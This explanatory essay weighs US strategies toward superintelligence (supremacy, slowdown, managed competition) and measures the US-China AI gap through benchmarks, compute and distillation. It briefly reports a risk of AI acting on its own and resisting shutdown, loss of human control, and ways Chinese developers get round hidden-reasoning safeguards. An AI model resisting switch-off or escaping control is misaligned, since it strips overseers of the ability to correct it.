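# Supremacy, slowdown or managed competition: US strategy toward artificial superintelligence

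## The choice and its terms

Artificial superintelligence would be AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, and experts disagree about when or whether anyone will. The United States government still has to plan for it, because most of the firms with a real chance of building it are American and most of the others are Chinese. American strategists have proposed three broad courses: reach superintelligence first and dominate, slow the technology down, or compete with China within agreed limits while protecting the American lead.

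Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most cognitive work, and most people expect it to come before artificial superintelligence (ASI). The boundary between the two is loose. Jim Mitre and Joel Predd work at RAND, a nonprofit research organization that has long advised the US government. Their paper *On the Geopolitics of AGI* defines AGI as human-level or superhuman-level cognition across a wide variety of tasks, which covers both. Webster (2025), in *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power*, uses the term only for human-level intelligence. Much of what strategists write about AGI therefore applies to ASI too, and readers need to check which one an author means.

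A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time, so which models qualify changes as the technology improves. heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* reports that the National Security Agency will use a secret benchmark to decide what counts as a frontier model under a voluntary scheme Trump set up in June 2026. Compute is the chips and processing capacity that developers use to train and run models. Recursive self-improvement is AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round of research better or faster. Whether this happens, and how strongly each round feeds the next, matters to almost every argument about strategy.

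### "Super Intelligence" in official use

On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The order's text, printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives SI the meaning that a federal statute already gives AI. According to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, the statute defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of human-defined objectives. This definition is broad enough to include a spam filter. Trump also told his science adviser to propose a new legal definition within 60 days, but the old one applies until Congress or a later presidential action replaces it.

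A week before the order, Croxton (2026) pointed out in *'Super Intelligence'* that Trump was rebranding AI with an existing term of art. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) warned of confusion, since scientists reserve the term for AI that beats humans at every conceivable task.

An official statement about SI therefore need not concern ASI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an understanding between Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA, the US government's broadcaster, reported it as a rule about "SI", though it covers targeting software that exists today. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reported the creation of a body whose name does not indicate whether it will work on ASI. Trump said in November that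 the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make the term "super intelligence" mandatory, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026), so the usage may spread to company filings. Members of Congress who want to ban "superintelligence", however, use the word in the researchers' sense.

### Three strategies

A supremacy strategy aims to reach superintelligence first, and by enough to gain a lasting advantage over every rival. Proponents of the all-out version, a sprint, expect that the first country to get there will become more productive, use the surplus to pull further ahead, and end up in a position that nobody can contest. Webster, who describes this view without endorsing it, explains what it would require. The United States would build data centers and power plants as fast as it could, hoard advanced chips,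 act to stunt China's AGI development, and let other defense programs wait, possibly including its next fighter aircraft and attack submarine. If AGI then failed to arrive, the country would have spent hundreds of billions of dollars and left China room to cement its industrial dominance.

Trump is the most prominent advocate of American primacy. His January 2025 order, whose policy clause appears in the Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, commits the country to sustain and enhance its "global artificial intelligence (AI) dominance". AI dominance is a looser goal than a sprint to ASI, and his administration has not adopted the sacrifices on Webster's list.

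A slowdown is any deliberate reduction in the speed of AI capability progress. Its mild form is pacing, which limits the rate of progress without stopping it, and its strong form is a moratorium, an agreed halt above a stated level of capability or compute. A slowdown is meant to allow more time for alignment research, the work of making AI systems reliably do what their designers intend. This research may need years that it won't have if the industry is unrestrained. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* makes the core argument that, in some realistic scenarios, humanity ends up dead or disempowered without that extra time. For a slowdown to succeed, researchers must use the time well, and either rivals must slow down too or the United States must have a large enough lead to slow down without being overtaken.

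Senator Bernie Sanders advocates the strong form of a slowdown. In September 2026, he and Representative Greg Casar proposed banning superintelligence and creating a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Tom's Hardware reports that the penalties would match those for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Because an American statute alone would leave Chinese laboratories free to continue, the debate over slowdowns quickly becomes a debate over treaties.

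Managed competition means keeping a lead through export controls and alliances while agreeing with China on limits and communication channels. The aim is to stay ahead without provoking a war or causing an accident. It can succeed only if controls on chips and models slow China and Beijing still finds some limits worth accepting from the government that imposes those controls. The essay in Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* takes this position, arguing that the United States can extend its military, economic and technological advantages over China while managing the real risks that AI creates. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) take a similar position in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They judge an all-out race to be a serious national security risk and draw on the Cold War, when nuclear rivals found some stability.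 Under their plan, a more resilient AI ecosystem would deter conflict, so the United States would not have to win a race to be safe.

Other analysts divide the positions differently. Mazarr and Agachi (2025) use six archetypal strategies in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*. Webster's "marathoners" expect AI to change the economy sector by sector and think adoption will matter more than a breakthrough. His "skeptics" believe AGI is decades away if it comes at all, and so see overbuilding as the main danger. The three-way division is still useful because it isolates a real disagreement over whether the United States should ever accept a limit on its own development in return for a Chinese one. Advocates of supremacy and of managed competition disagree on this, though both want to keep advanced chips from China. Advocates of a slowdown would gladly make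 that trade, and some would accept the limit even if China did not.

### Why the question comes down to two countries

Training a frontier model takes many specialized chips, a lot of money, a small number of very skilled researchers, and an organization that can put them together. Only the United States and China have all of these at scale. Nvidia and other American companies design most of the leading AI chips, so Washington can withhold them even though Taiwan manufactures them. Most American investment in AI is private. Webster put private investment at $109 billion for 2024, against $3.3 billion of federal spending on AI research and development in fiscal year 2025, and the industry's spending has grown greatly since. American strategy has to work through private companies because the government owns no frontier laboratory.

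China has four times America's population, many strong engineers, and laboratories such as DeepSeek that publish competitive models, but it lacks easy access to the best chips. It is unclear whether its leaders want to race for AGI. In August 2025, Webster found little public evidence that the Chinese state saw an AGI breakthrough as a serious medium-term threat, and he cited reports that many of China's AI data centers stood unused. He also acknowledged that Beijing might be pursuing AGI covertly. This evidence is more than a year old and predates the 2026 summits, so it should carry modest weight now.

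### Two dangers and five problems

Every strategy trades off two dangers. The first is losing control of the technology, so that AI systems pursue ends nobody intended and people cannot stop them. In a November 2026 essay that VOA quoted, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people. The second danger is falling behind China, so that it has capabilities the United States cannot counter.

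In an interview with RAND, Mitre explained why it is hard to avoid both dangers. A crash program modeled on the Manhattan Project makes sense if the lead is all that matters, but it might spur China to race and so make the world less stable. A moratorium deals with the danger of a rogue AI but risks letting China or another country pull ahead and perhaps weaponize the technology. Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, in a passage that *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* reproduces, noted that a rival's project can threaten everyone's survival if the rival loses control of it, and its competitors' survival if the rival keeps control of a powerful enough system. Better security at American laboratories, however, reduces both dangers, because the theft of a model would end the US lead and put a dangerous system in the hands of people who may be less careful.

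In a RAND paper of February 2025, Mitre and Predd split the two dangers into five more specific problems. Mitre presented them to a Senate subcommittee the next month (Mitre 2025, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*). He asked the senators to imagine a laboratory announcing a model that could, at the touch of a button, do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of humans.

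Such a model might yield a wonder weapon, the first of the five problems. Mitre's example is a cyberattack so thorough that the victim cannot strike back by the same means. AGI might also shift the balance of power more slowly by changing what wins wars, such as whether it is easier to hide forces or to find them, and whether large numbers of weapons beat precise ones. Mitre draws on the history of military innovation, which suggests that adopting a new technology well matters more than inventing it first. If so, a plan to invent AGI first must also cover how to adopt it.

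Mitre's third problem is misuse by non-experts. AGI could act as a "malicious mentor" that walks an amateur through making a dangerous weapon, although he conceded that knowing how to build such a weapon is not the same as building it. The fourth problem is AI that acts on its own and, in the extreme case, resists being switched off. The fifth is instability. States that believe a rival is close to a decisive capability may arm or strike first, even if they are wrong.

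Each strategy addresses some of these five problems better than others. A sprint mainly addresses the wonder weapon, and it makes instability worse. It probably also makes loss of control more likely, since haste leaves less time for testing. A moratorium addresses AI acting on its own and delays future tools that amateurs could misuse, but it does nothing about models already in circulation. If it fails to bind China, it also leaves the United States exposed to a wonder weapon built elsewhere. Managed competition partly addresses all five problems but may do too little about any one of them. Mitre advised that a sensible strategy should not "over-optimize" for a single problem. That advice is sound while the five look comparably serious, but not if one of them, such as loss of control, turns out to be far more likely or far worse than the rest.

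### What the choice turns on

The choice depends partly on how hard advanced AI is to control. If ordinary engineering is enough, delay adds little safety and could lose the United States its lead. But if control requires discoveries nobody has made yet, winning the race could mean being the first to lose control of the technology.

*Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* compares cooperative development, strategic advantage and a global moratorium, a division close to the one used here, across different timelines and levels of alignment difficulty. It finds cooperation most effective when timelines are long and alignment is easy. A bid for strategic advantage becomes more viable when timelines are short or alignment is moderately hard, particularly if international cooperation looks unlikely. But short timelines could also count against such a bid, because they leave alignment researchers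 as little time to work as they leave diplomats to negotiate.

The remaining unknown is whether a lead lasts. The essay on the Kritik Bakis site raises the questions of whether rivals will find breakthroughs easy to copy and whether China is truly racing for the frontier. A lead that is easy to copy is a poor reason to take risks, but recursive self-improvement would make a lead more valuable. Suppose, for illustration, that a leader starts six months ahead of a follower and each new generation of AI takes 12 months to build. The leader is then never more than one generation ahead. Now suppose instead that each generation halves the time its developer needs to build the next. The leader finishes its generations at months 12, 18 and 21, while the follower finishes its first at month 18 and its second at month 24. At month 21 the leader has its third generation and the follower has only its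 first, although the follower is still just six months behind. If the follower can copy the leader's work within weeks, most of that advantage disappears.

### US policy in December 2026

The Trump administration rejects a slowdown. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump said he opposed anything that would "control or stifle" the technology, VOA reported. His administration relies on a voluntary accord with six AI firms, signed on the day of the renaming order (Compton, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). It restricts sales of advanced chips to China while licensing some, and on November 16 it also issued rules against remote access to certain chips, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). It has also opened talks with Beijing, which in September produced an agreement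 to set up a safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The declared goal is dominance, but the combination of chip controls and talks looks more like managed competition.

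## How far ahead the United States is

Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models three to nine months behind the best American ones. These estimates measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese models are now, not how long China will need to reach the current American level. scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that any estimate of the time China will need depends on assumptions about compute, talent and how much AI speeds up research. If the two countries progress at different speeds, China might need a year to close a six-month gap, or might never close it.

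### Measuring the gap

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, has one of the most systematic measures of the US lead over China. Its Capabilities Index combines results from many standard tests, or benchmarks, into a single score. For each day since 2023, Epoch takes the best Chinese score and works out how long ago the leading American model last scored at or below it, treating scores within one point as equal. The gap has averaged seven months. It peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed OpenAI's GPT-4, and has been as short as four months.

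That average covers models up to December 2025, but a later Epoch comparison of GLM 5.3, from the Chinese firm Zhipu, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 gave a similar gap of six to seven months. The average is more reliable than any single measurement because the measured gap grows every day between Chinese releases, and then one new model can cut it by months. Individual scores are also noisy. Epoch gave Alibaba's Qwen3-Max 145.3 points, with a confidence interval from 139.8 to 153.2. The top of that range is just below the 154.0 points of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, one of the best American models of 2025.

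Epoch found that the US-China gap closely resembles the gap between proprietary and open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. This is unsurprising, because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are not. Other estimates of the open-weight lag are slightly shorter. Shayne Longpre, a doctoral candidate at MIT, cited Epoch's research in telling Fast Company Middle East that the lag was three to six months. Mozilla gave the same range in September, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Open-weight estimates exclude closed Chinese models, such as ByteDance's, so they may overstate China's lag.

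The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses a narrower measure, covering only cyber skills. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that AISI found leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind closed frontier models, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. A model can be good at finding software flaws and still lag in other fields, though NDTV presents the result as general. In a discussion published by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), Chris McGuire said a joint US-UK government assessment found Kimi K3, which the Beijing startup Moonshot AI launched in July, about six months behind on cyber.

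The most quoted figure for the US lead comes from Stanford University's AI Index and is probably the least informative. The Next Web (2026) reports that the Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent in March 2026, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points on major benchmarks in May 2023. The two figures do not seem to measure the same thing. The 2.7 percent matches the difference between Claude Opus 4.6's score of 1,503 and a ByteDance model's 1,464 on Arena, a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Arena scores work like chess ratings, so their zero point is arbitrary and a percentage difference means little. A 39-point difference means that voters would prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time. This is evidence of what users like, but many of their questions are too easy to separate the best models,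 and the result cannot be converted into a lead in months.

Single releases shift opinion more than they shift any of these averages. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) appeared in July, after Kimi K3 topped Arena's coding leaderboard. In late November, Tom's Hardware reported that the best American model scored 65 on another composite index, from Artificial Analysis, and the best Chinese model scored 47. Part of that gap comes from a recent change in the index's methods.

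Dating models by their public release probably understates the American lead. Suppose an American laboratory finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and a Chinese laboratory finishes an equally good one in August and releases it at once. The release dates are four months apart, but the true gap is seven months. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models internal for months, while there is evidence that Chinese laboratories rush theirs out. It therefore adds two months to the lead. That figure is the writer's personal estimate, and secret models are hard to count, but adjusting the lead upward seems right.

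### From compute to months

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated the American lead from chips instead of test scores. According to ChinaTalk, IFP found that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. IFP inferred from how capabilities have grown with compute in the past that this advantage should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. It then estimated that distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, reduces the lead by about 6.5 months. That leaves about 6.5 months, close to the lag that benchmarks show.

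The conversion from compute to months needs one more number, the yearly growth in effective compute. Effective compute is the amount of hardware used, multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If the hardware in use grows fourfold in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows twelvefold. A follower with a sixteenth of the leader's compute is as far behind as the time the leader took to grow sixteenfold:

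months of lead = 12 × ln(compute ratio) / ln(yearly growth in effective compute)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. IFP's 16-fold ratio and 13-month lead are consistent if effective compute grows about 13-fold a year. The same ratio gives a longer lead if growth is slower, because the follower then takes longer to reach the leader's present level.

| Compute ratio | Lead at 5-fold yearly growth | Lead at 13-fold yearly growth |
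|---|---|---|
| 4 to 1 | 10 months | 6.5 months |
| 10 to 1 | 17 months | 11 months |
| 16 to 1 | 21 months | 13 months |
| 100 to 1 | 34 months | 22 months |

80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* likens the help from distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. As the first row shows, that would turn a ratio of 16 to 1 into 4 to 1, and so halve the lead.

The growth rate is the weakest part of the estimate. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years, which implies yearly growth of between about threefold and tenfold. At those rates, a 16-fold advantage would be a lead of 14 to 29 months. The assumed growth rate also determines how much of the compute gap China must be making up by other means. With an observed lag of seven months, a compute lead of 13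 months leaves six months to explain, and a compute lead of 21 months leaves 14.

The compute ratio is also uncertain, but this uncertainty matters less. At 13-fold annual growth, a ratio of 10 to 1 instead of 16 to 1 shortens the US lead by only about two months. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the US share of total capacity at 77 percent and China's at 12 percent, a ratio of about 6 to 1. An IFP report puts the national ratio at about 10 to 1. National totals may be the wrong measure, since each country's chips are split among many companies. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that the compute in a single project matters instead, so China could narrow the gap by pooling its chips.

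IFP's distillation figure also has little evidence behind it. It draws on experiments in which DeepSeek trained smaller models on answers from R1, the reasoning model that made the company famous in January 2025. The results may not hold for models near the frontier. The formula also assumes that both sides have equally good algorithms at any moment. If Chinese laboratories got some of their algorithms from American research, a China cut off from all American work would be more than 13 months behind. The estimate is still the best available explanation of why the gap is not larger, but its two halves, 6.5 months from distillation and 6.5 months remaining, could each be off by several months.

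The IFP report gives a current lead of about eight months and cites an industry estimate that stopping distillation could add about seven more. The total of about 15 months is fairly close to the 13-month figure, though the two estimates are not fully independent if both depend on what American companies know about the copying of their models.

### Distillation and drafting

Developers routinely use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) notes that OpenAI sells tools for this. American companies object to rivals distilling their models without permission, a practice the companies call adversarial distillation. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) replies that the technique is widely accepted in the industry. Both descriptions are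 accurate, and the dispute is over consent and the terms of service.

Distillation lets a follower skip the most expensive part of developing a model. American laboratories increasingly improve their models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many ways to solve a problem and learns from those that succeed. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that such techniques take more than half of American firms' computing resources, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A rival can instead collect the solutions these models produce and train its own model on them. In one DeepSeek experiment, training on 800,000 examples from the company's strongest model raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6 to 45.8 percent.

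Distillation is one form of drafting, a term ChinaTalk takes from cycling, where a rider close behind another meets less wind. A laboratory a few months behind can skip methods that have failed for the leader, read its published research, and hire people who have heard what works. It can also buy training data and practice environments for a fraction of what the leader paid, or steal secrets. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) therefore divides Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part that comes from the United States, which includes smuggled chips. It singles out distillation because it may matter a great deal and American companies can do something about it. The division also matters for predicting what would happen to the lead if the United States slowed down, since a follower that drafts would slow down as well.

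Anthropic's disclosures give some idea of the scale. In February 2026 it described campaigns by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. These used over 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to Toner's (2026) testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of the exchanges and concentrated on agentic coding, in which a model writes and runs software by itself. In September, Anthropic reported that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages in five months. Alibaba alone had exchanged 151 million in three months, according to 80,000 Hours. ChinaTalk reports that Alibaba's campaign targeted software engineering and long tasks.

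These counts come from Anthropic, which competes with the accused firms and wants Congress to outlaw the practice, and they include only what Anthropic judged to be distillation. A high volume also doesn't necessarily mean a large benefit. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the impact of the February campaigns "very mixed" and says most distillation is the fairly benign use of one model to clean up data for another. But Epoch estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process and generate) from Claude, and about 4 billion were enough to distill R1. At that volume, the campaigns very likely helped.

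Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect extraction. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data that distillers harvest by 90 to 99 percent and may cost it 5 to 7 percent of its revenue. OpenAI says that testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning has fallen from 54 percent to less than 1 percent. Nobody outside the companies appears to have confirmed these figures, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the safeguards.

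ChinaTalk describes several ways Chinese developers can learn from American models whose reasoning is hidden. A gray market in China resells access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some resellers also sell their customers' conversations as training data. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. In coding, customers necessarily see the commands the model issues and the code it writes, and they can check the code by running it. Hiding the reasoning therefore protects American firms least in coding, where Chinese models are closest to American ones.

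If the countermeasures work, the gap should widen over the next few generations of models. Tom's Hardware suggests that it may already be widening toward nine months, but Chinese firms lost access to rented chips at about the same time, so it will be hard to tell which change was responsible. Anthropic, which would benefit commercially from both policies, claims in an essay on AI leadership in 2028 that closing off both chips and distillation could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months.

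### Whether efficiency can replace chips

Some observers attribute the small gap to Chinese ingenuity instead. Their best example is R1, which Epoch estimates took about a tenth of the compute of o1, the OpenAI model it resembled, though the figure for o1 is speculative. Chinese laboratories have made real innovations, and AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* says they lead the world in research on making models efficient.

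Efficiency can offset a shortage of chips, however, only if it helps the follower more than the leader. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether it does, for a laboratory with a tenth of its rival's compute. Such a laboratory could invent better methods, but only by running experiments, which consume most of a laboratory's compute. American firms can run more experiments and pay researchers more. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, according to research cited in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*.

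The laboratory could also copy its rival's methods. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. But even a laboratory that learned every secret on release day would need perhaps three months to train its own model. American firms can copy Chinese methods too, especially when Chinese laboratories publish their models. To match American firms that have 16 times as much compute, Chinese laboratories would have to get 16 times as much out of each chip and keep their rivals from learning how, which is hard to do if they publish.

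Epoch concludes that distillation is the most promising route because it can give several-fold savings, though probably not tenfold. The savings are smaller for smaller student models. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, R1 scored 71.5 percent, while a student model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1 percent and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8 percent. A shortage of chips therefore limits what a laboratory can gain from copying as well as what it can discover itself. Distilled models also tend to do better on the benchmarks their makers had in mind than on other work, so benchmark comparisons may overstate their ability.

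Copying another company's model is also a poor way to overtake it. Zhang Yiming, ByteDance's founder, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to one Chinese outlet, he argued that distillation could keep narrowing the gap but would make it hard to surpass the original. On this evidence, Epoch seems right that efficiency probably cannot make up for having a tenth of the compute. A breakthrough that Chinese laboratories kept to themselves or a large new supply of chips could overturn that conclusion.

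### Deployment, robots and energy

China can be behind in frontier models and ahead elsewhere because the leads depend on different things. A frontier model needs many advanced chips in one place. Spreading AI through an economy needs models that are good enough and inexpensive, and companies that know how to use them. Chinese policy emphasizes spreading AI. Chan testified to a House committee that national programs such as "AI Plus" aim to bring AI into manufacturing, health care and government services.

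Low prices and open weights help Chinese models spread. CFR put the price of DeepSeek's V4 at no more than a quarter of what American competitors charge. In *Two Loops*, Luong (2026) counted more than 100,000 models built on Alibaba's Qwen series and argued that wide use brings improvements, which bring wider use. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief argued that China is probably winning the race to deploy AI and that it is only two to three months behind at the frontier. The piece gives no method for the second figure, which is well below most measured estimates.

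China's lead in deployment is uncertain. Downloads don't measure productive use, and 80,000 Hours reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. China's lead in robots is clearer, as it accounted for 54 percent of the world's industrial robot installations in 2024. That reflects the size of its factories more than the quality of its AI, although the factories could become a large advantage if frontier models learn to control machines well. The United States leads in data centers, with 5,427, and in private AI investment, with $285.9 billion in 2025, according to MeriTalk's summary of the Stanford index.

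China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, and according to IFP's report, it added more than 430 gigawatts of wind and solar capacity in 2025 alone. Qian responds that industry uses almost two-thirds of Chinese electricity and that power can't replace missing chips, though cheap power makes inefficient chips more practical to run. For now, electricity is more likely to hold back the United States, which has the chips but needs power for them. New American transmission lines take about ten years on average to plan, permit and build. If China obtained enough chips within that time, its surplus power would start to help it develop frontier AI too.

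## The case for supremacy

The argument for supremacy has four steps. First, AI takes over AI research, so progress speeds up. Second, a lead of months grows into a large gap in capability. Third, the leader turns that capability into military and economic power. Fourth, the power lasts because rivals can neither catch up nor resist. The leader would then have a decisive advantage, meaning it could impose its will on all other states, militarily or otherwise.

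The argument for supremacy works only if all four of its steps hold. If each had a 70 percent chance of holding given the earlier ones (an invented figure), the whole argument would have a 24 percent chance. A skeptic can fairly call that unlikely, but an advocate can reply that a 24 percent chance of living at another state's mercy justifies a great deal of spending and risk.

### What the advocates propose

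Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the argument famous in June 2024 with his essay *Situational Awareness*. He extrapolated the growth of effective compute and concluded that superintelligence might well arrive before the end of the decade. He expected millions of AI agents to take over AI research, where they might make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) recounts his prediction that frightening demonstrations or attacks would then lead the president to consider drastic proposals, up to nationalizing the research. Aschenbrenner also argued that a lead makes AI safer, because a country two years ahead can spend some of that time on safety work, while a country two months ahead probably can't.

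In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. The measures it listed, such as multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data center companies, were closer to ordinary procurement than to the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb.

Jeremie and Edouard Harris interviewed more than 100 specialists, from laboratory executives to former special forces operators, about how a national superintelligence project could work. They think the right project could give the United States a decisive and possibly permanent advantage. But they are scathing about the present course because they believe the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier laboratory. They consider it quite possible that Chinese spies will watch an American laboratory approach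 superintelligence, steal what they need, hinder its remaining work and hand the technology to Chinese companies to finish. Until the laboratories are secure, they write, "there is no lead for us to lose." Securing them would take time because American data centers depend on Chinese components that would take years to replace. So although the Harrises favor a national project, they object to sprinting first and fixing security later.

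The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, favors lighter regulation, more data centers and exports of American AI to allies. According to the plan, the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and reap the economic and military benefits. The Cipher Brief compares this approach to the races for the atomic bomb and for dominance in space, but the comparison is only partly fair because the plan doesn't depend on a single breakthrough.

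Officials have since used more dramatic language. In June, Treasury Secretary Bessent said that America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026). By September he was saying that there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). On November 17, Trump told Southeast Asian leaders in Manila, "We're leading everybody by a lot," and said the US would keep it that way (HeadTopics, *Trump Touts US Lead in Super Intelligence at ASEAN-US Summit in Manila*, 2026). Days later, the Egyptian newspaper El Watan (2026) reported him as claiming that whoever wins this race wins everything. A White House press release from the same week, *ICYMI* (2026), appears under a menu of top priorities that begins with "Lead the World in SI".

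### Two aims under one name

These statements mix the aim of keeping a lead, which means having better AI than China at any given time, with that of gaining a decisive advantage, which means getting so far ahead that China's response no longer matters. Trump's promise in Manila concerns the first, but his claim that the winner takes everything makes sense only for the second. Bessent warns about China pulling away, which the United States could prevent by staying roughly level.

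The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* objects that Washington's policymakers and most of its think tanks have adopted a winner-takes-all framework. That describes the rhetoric better than the policy. On November 10, Bessent said he expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The countries were still competing for supremacy at the time. A government that wants to stay ahead of a lasting rival has good reasons for such an exchange, and more of them than a government that expects to be beyond challenge in a few years.

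The two aims also need different evidence. Keeping a lead is justified if better AI is useful and falling behind is damaging, but seeking a decisive advantage is justified only if all four steps of the chain hold.

Some dangers remain even with a secure American lead. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) summarizes a report in which Daniel Remler argues that advanced Chinese AI systems threaten American security as they spread around the world, no matter how far ahead American systems are. He wants policymakers to measure the absolute danger from these systems and to stop treating AI as a race.

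### From months to a large gap

AI already does part of the work of AI research. Insiders at one laboratory told Harris and Harris that by February 2025 AI was writing as much as half of the laboratory's code. RAND's *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (2026), which summarizes a December article in *Foreign Affairs*, describes AI systems that generate hypotheses, run experiments and write up the results with little human help. These systems do best when a machine can check the answer, as it can with a mathematical proof. Much of AI research can be checked this way, since a researcher can measure whether a new training method works, but the choice of which problems to work on is harder to check.

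Automating AI research makes a country's lead grow only if research raises capability fast enough. In a simple model, let A be the capability of a country's AI and R the total research the country has done. If AI does all the research, R grows at a rate proportional to A. Suppose also that each doubling of R doubles A r times, so that A is proportional to R to the power r. Each doubling of capability then comes faster than the one before if r is above 1, and more slowly if r is below 1, because good ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.

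The table uses invented numbers. The leader's first doubling takes six months, and the follower goes through exactly the same stages six months later.

| r | Time for each new doubling | Leader's capability relative to follower's at month 6 | At month 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Twice as long as the last | 2 times | 1.3 times |
| 1 | Same as the last | 2 times | 2 times |
| 2 | 71 percent of the last | 2 times | 12 times |

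The gap in capability shrinks in the first row and grows very quickly in the third. Nobody knows the value of r. It is probably lower if research needs experiments on scarce chips, because more capable AI researchers would still have to wait for the same hardware.

The growth in the third row also can't continue for long. In the model, capability becomes infinite a little after month 20, so some practical limit must stop it before then. If progress levels off at that limit, the follower reaches the same level six months later. Even a true explosion in capability may therefore give the leader only a brief period of great superiority, unless the leader uses that period to stop the follower.

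Drexel (2026), in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, doubts that an intelligence explosion will come. He writes that even many optimistic researchers have grown skeptical of it, and that the competition is too close for either country to break away. His second point is about the present, though, while the argument for supremacy is that a lead of a few months will matter much more later than it does now. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, takes self-improving AI more seriously and concludes that it could leave middle powers such as India, Japan and the European Union permanently behind. He counts China as one of the two dominant AI powers, so his scenario could just as easily end with two superpowers as with one.

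### From capability to power

Aschenbrenner's best historical example is the 1991 Gulf War, when an American-led coalition destroyed one of the world's largest armies in about 100 hours of ground fighting. He put the coalition's technological lead at 20 to 30 years. For a six-month lead to be worth 20 years, the leader's military technology would have to advance 40 times as fast as normal. AI might speed up weapons design that much. But the leader would also have to build and test the weapons and train people to use them, and factories and proving grounds are harder to speed up than software.

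Cyber operations avoid most of these delays, so a short lead is most likely to matter there. Atlantic Council's *Mythos, not the Iran war, is the most significant geopolitical warning* describes Anthropic's Mythos model, which reportedly finds and exploits thousands of unknown software flaws by itself. The article takes this as a sign that advantage in war will go to whoever uses AI first. It also cites a senior American official who said OpenAI and Google were not far behind. If Chinese models trail by about half a year in cyber skills, as the British and American assessments suggest, the United States has roughly that long to exploit such a capability before China can match it.

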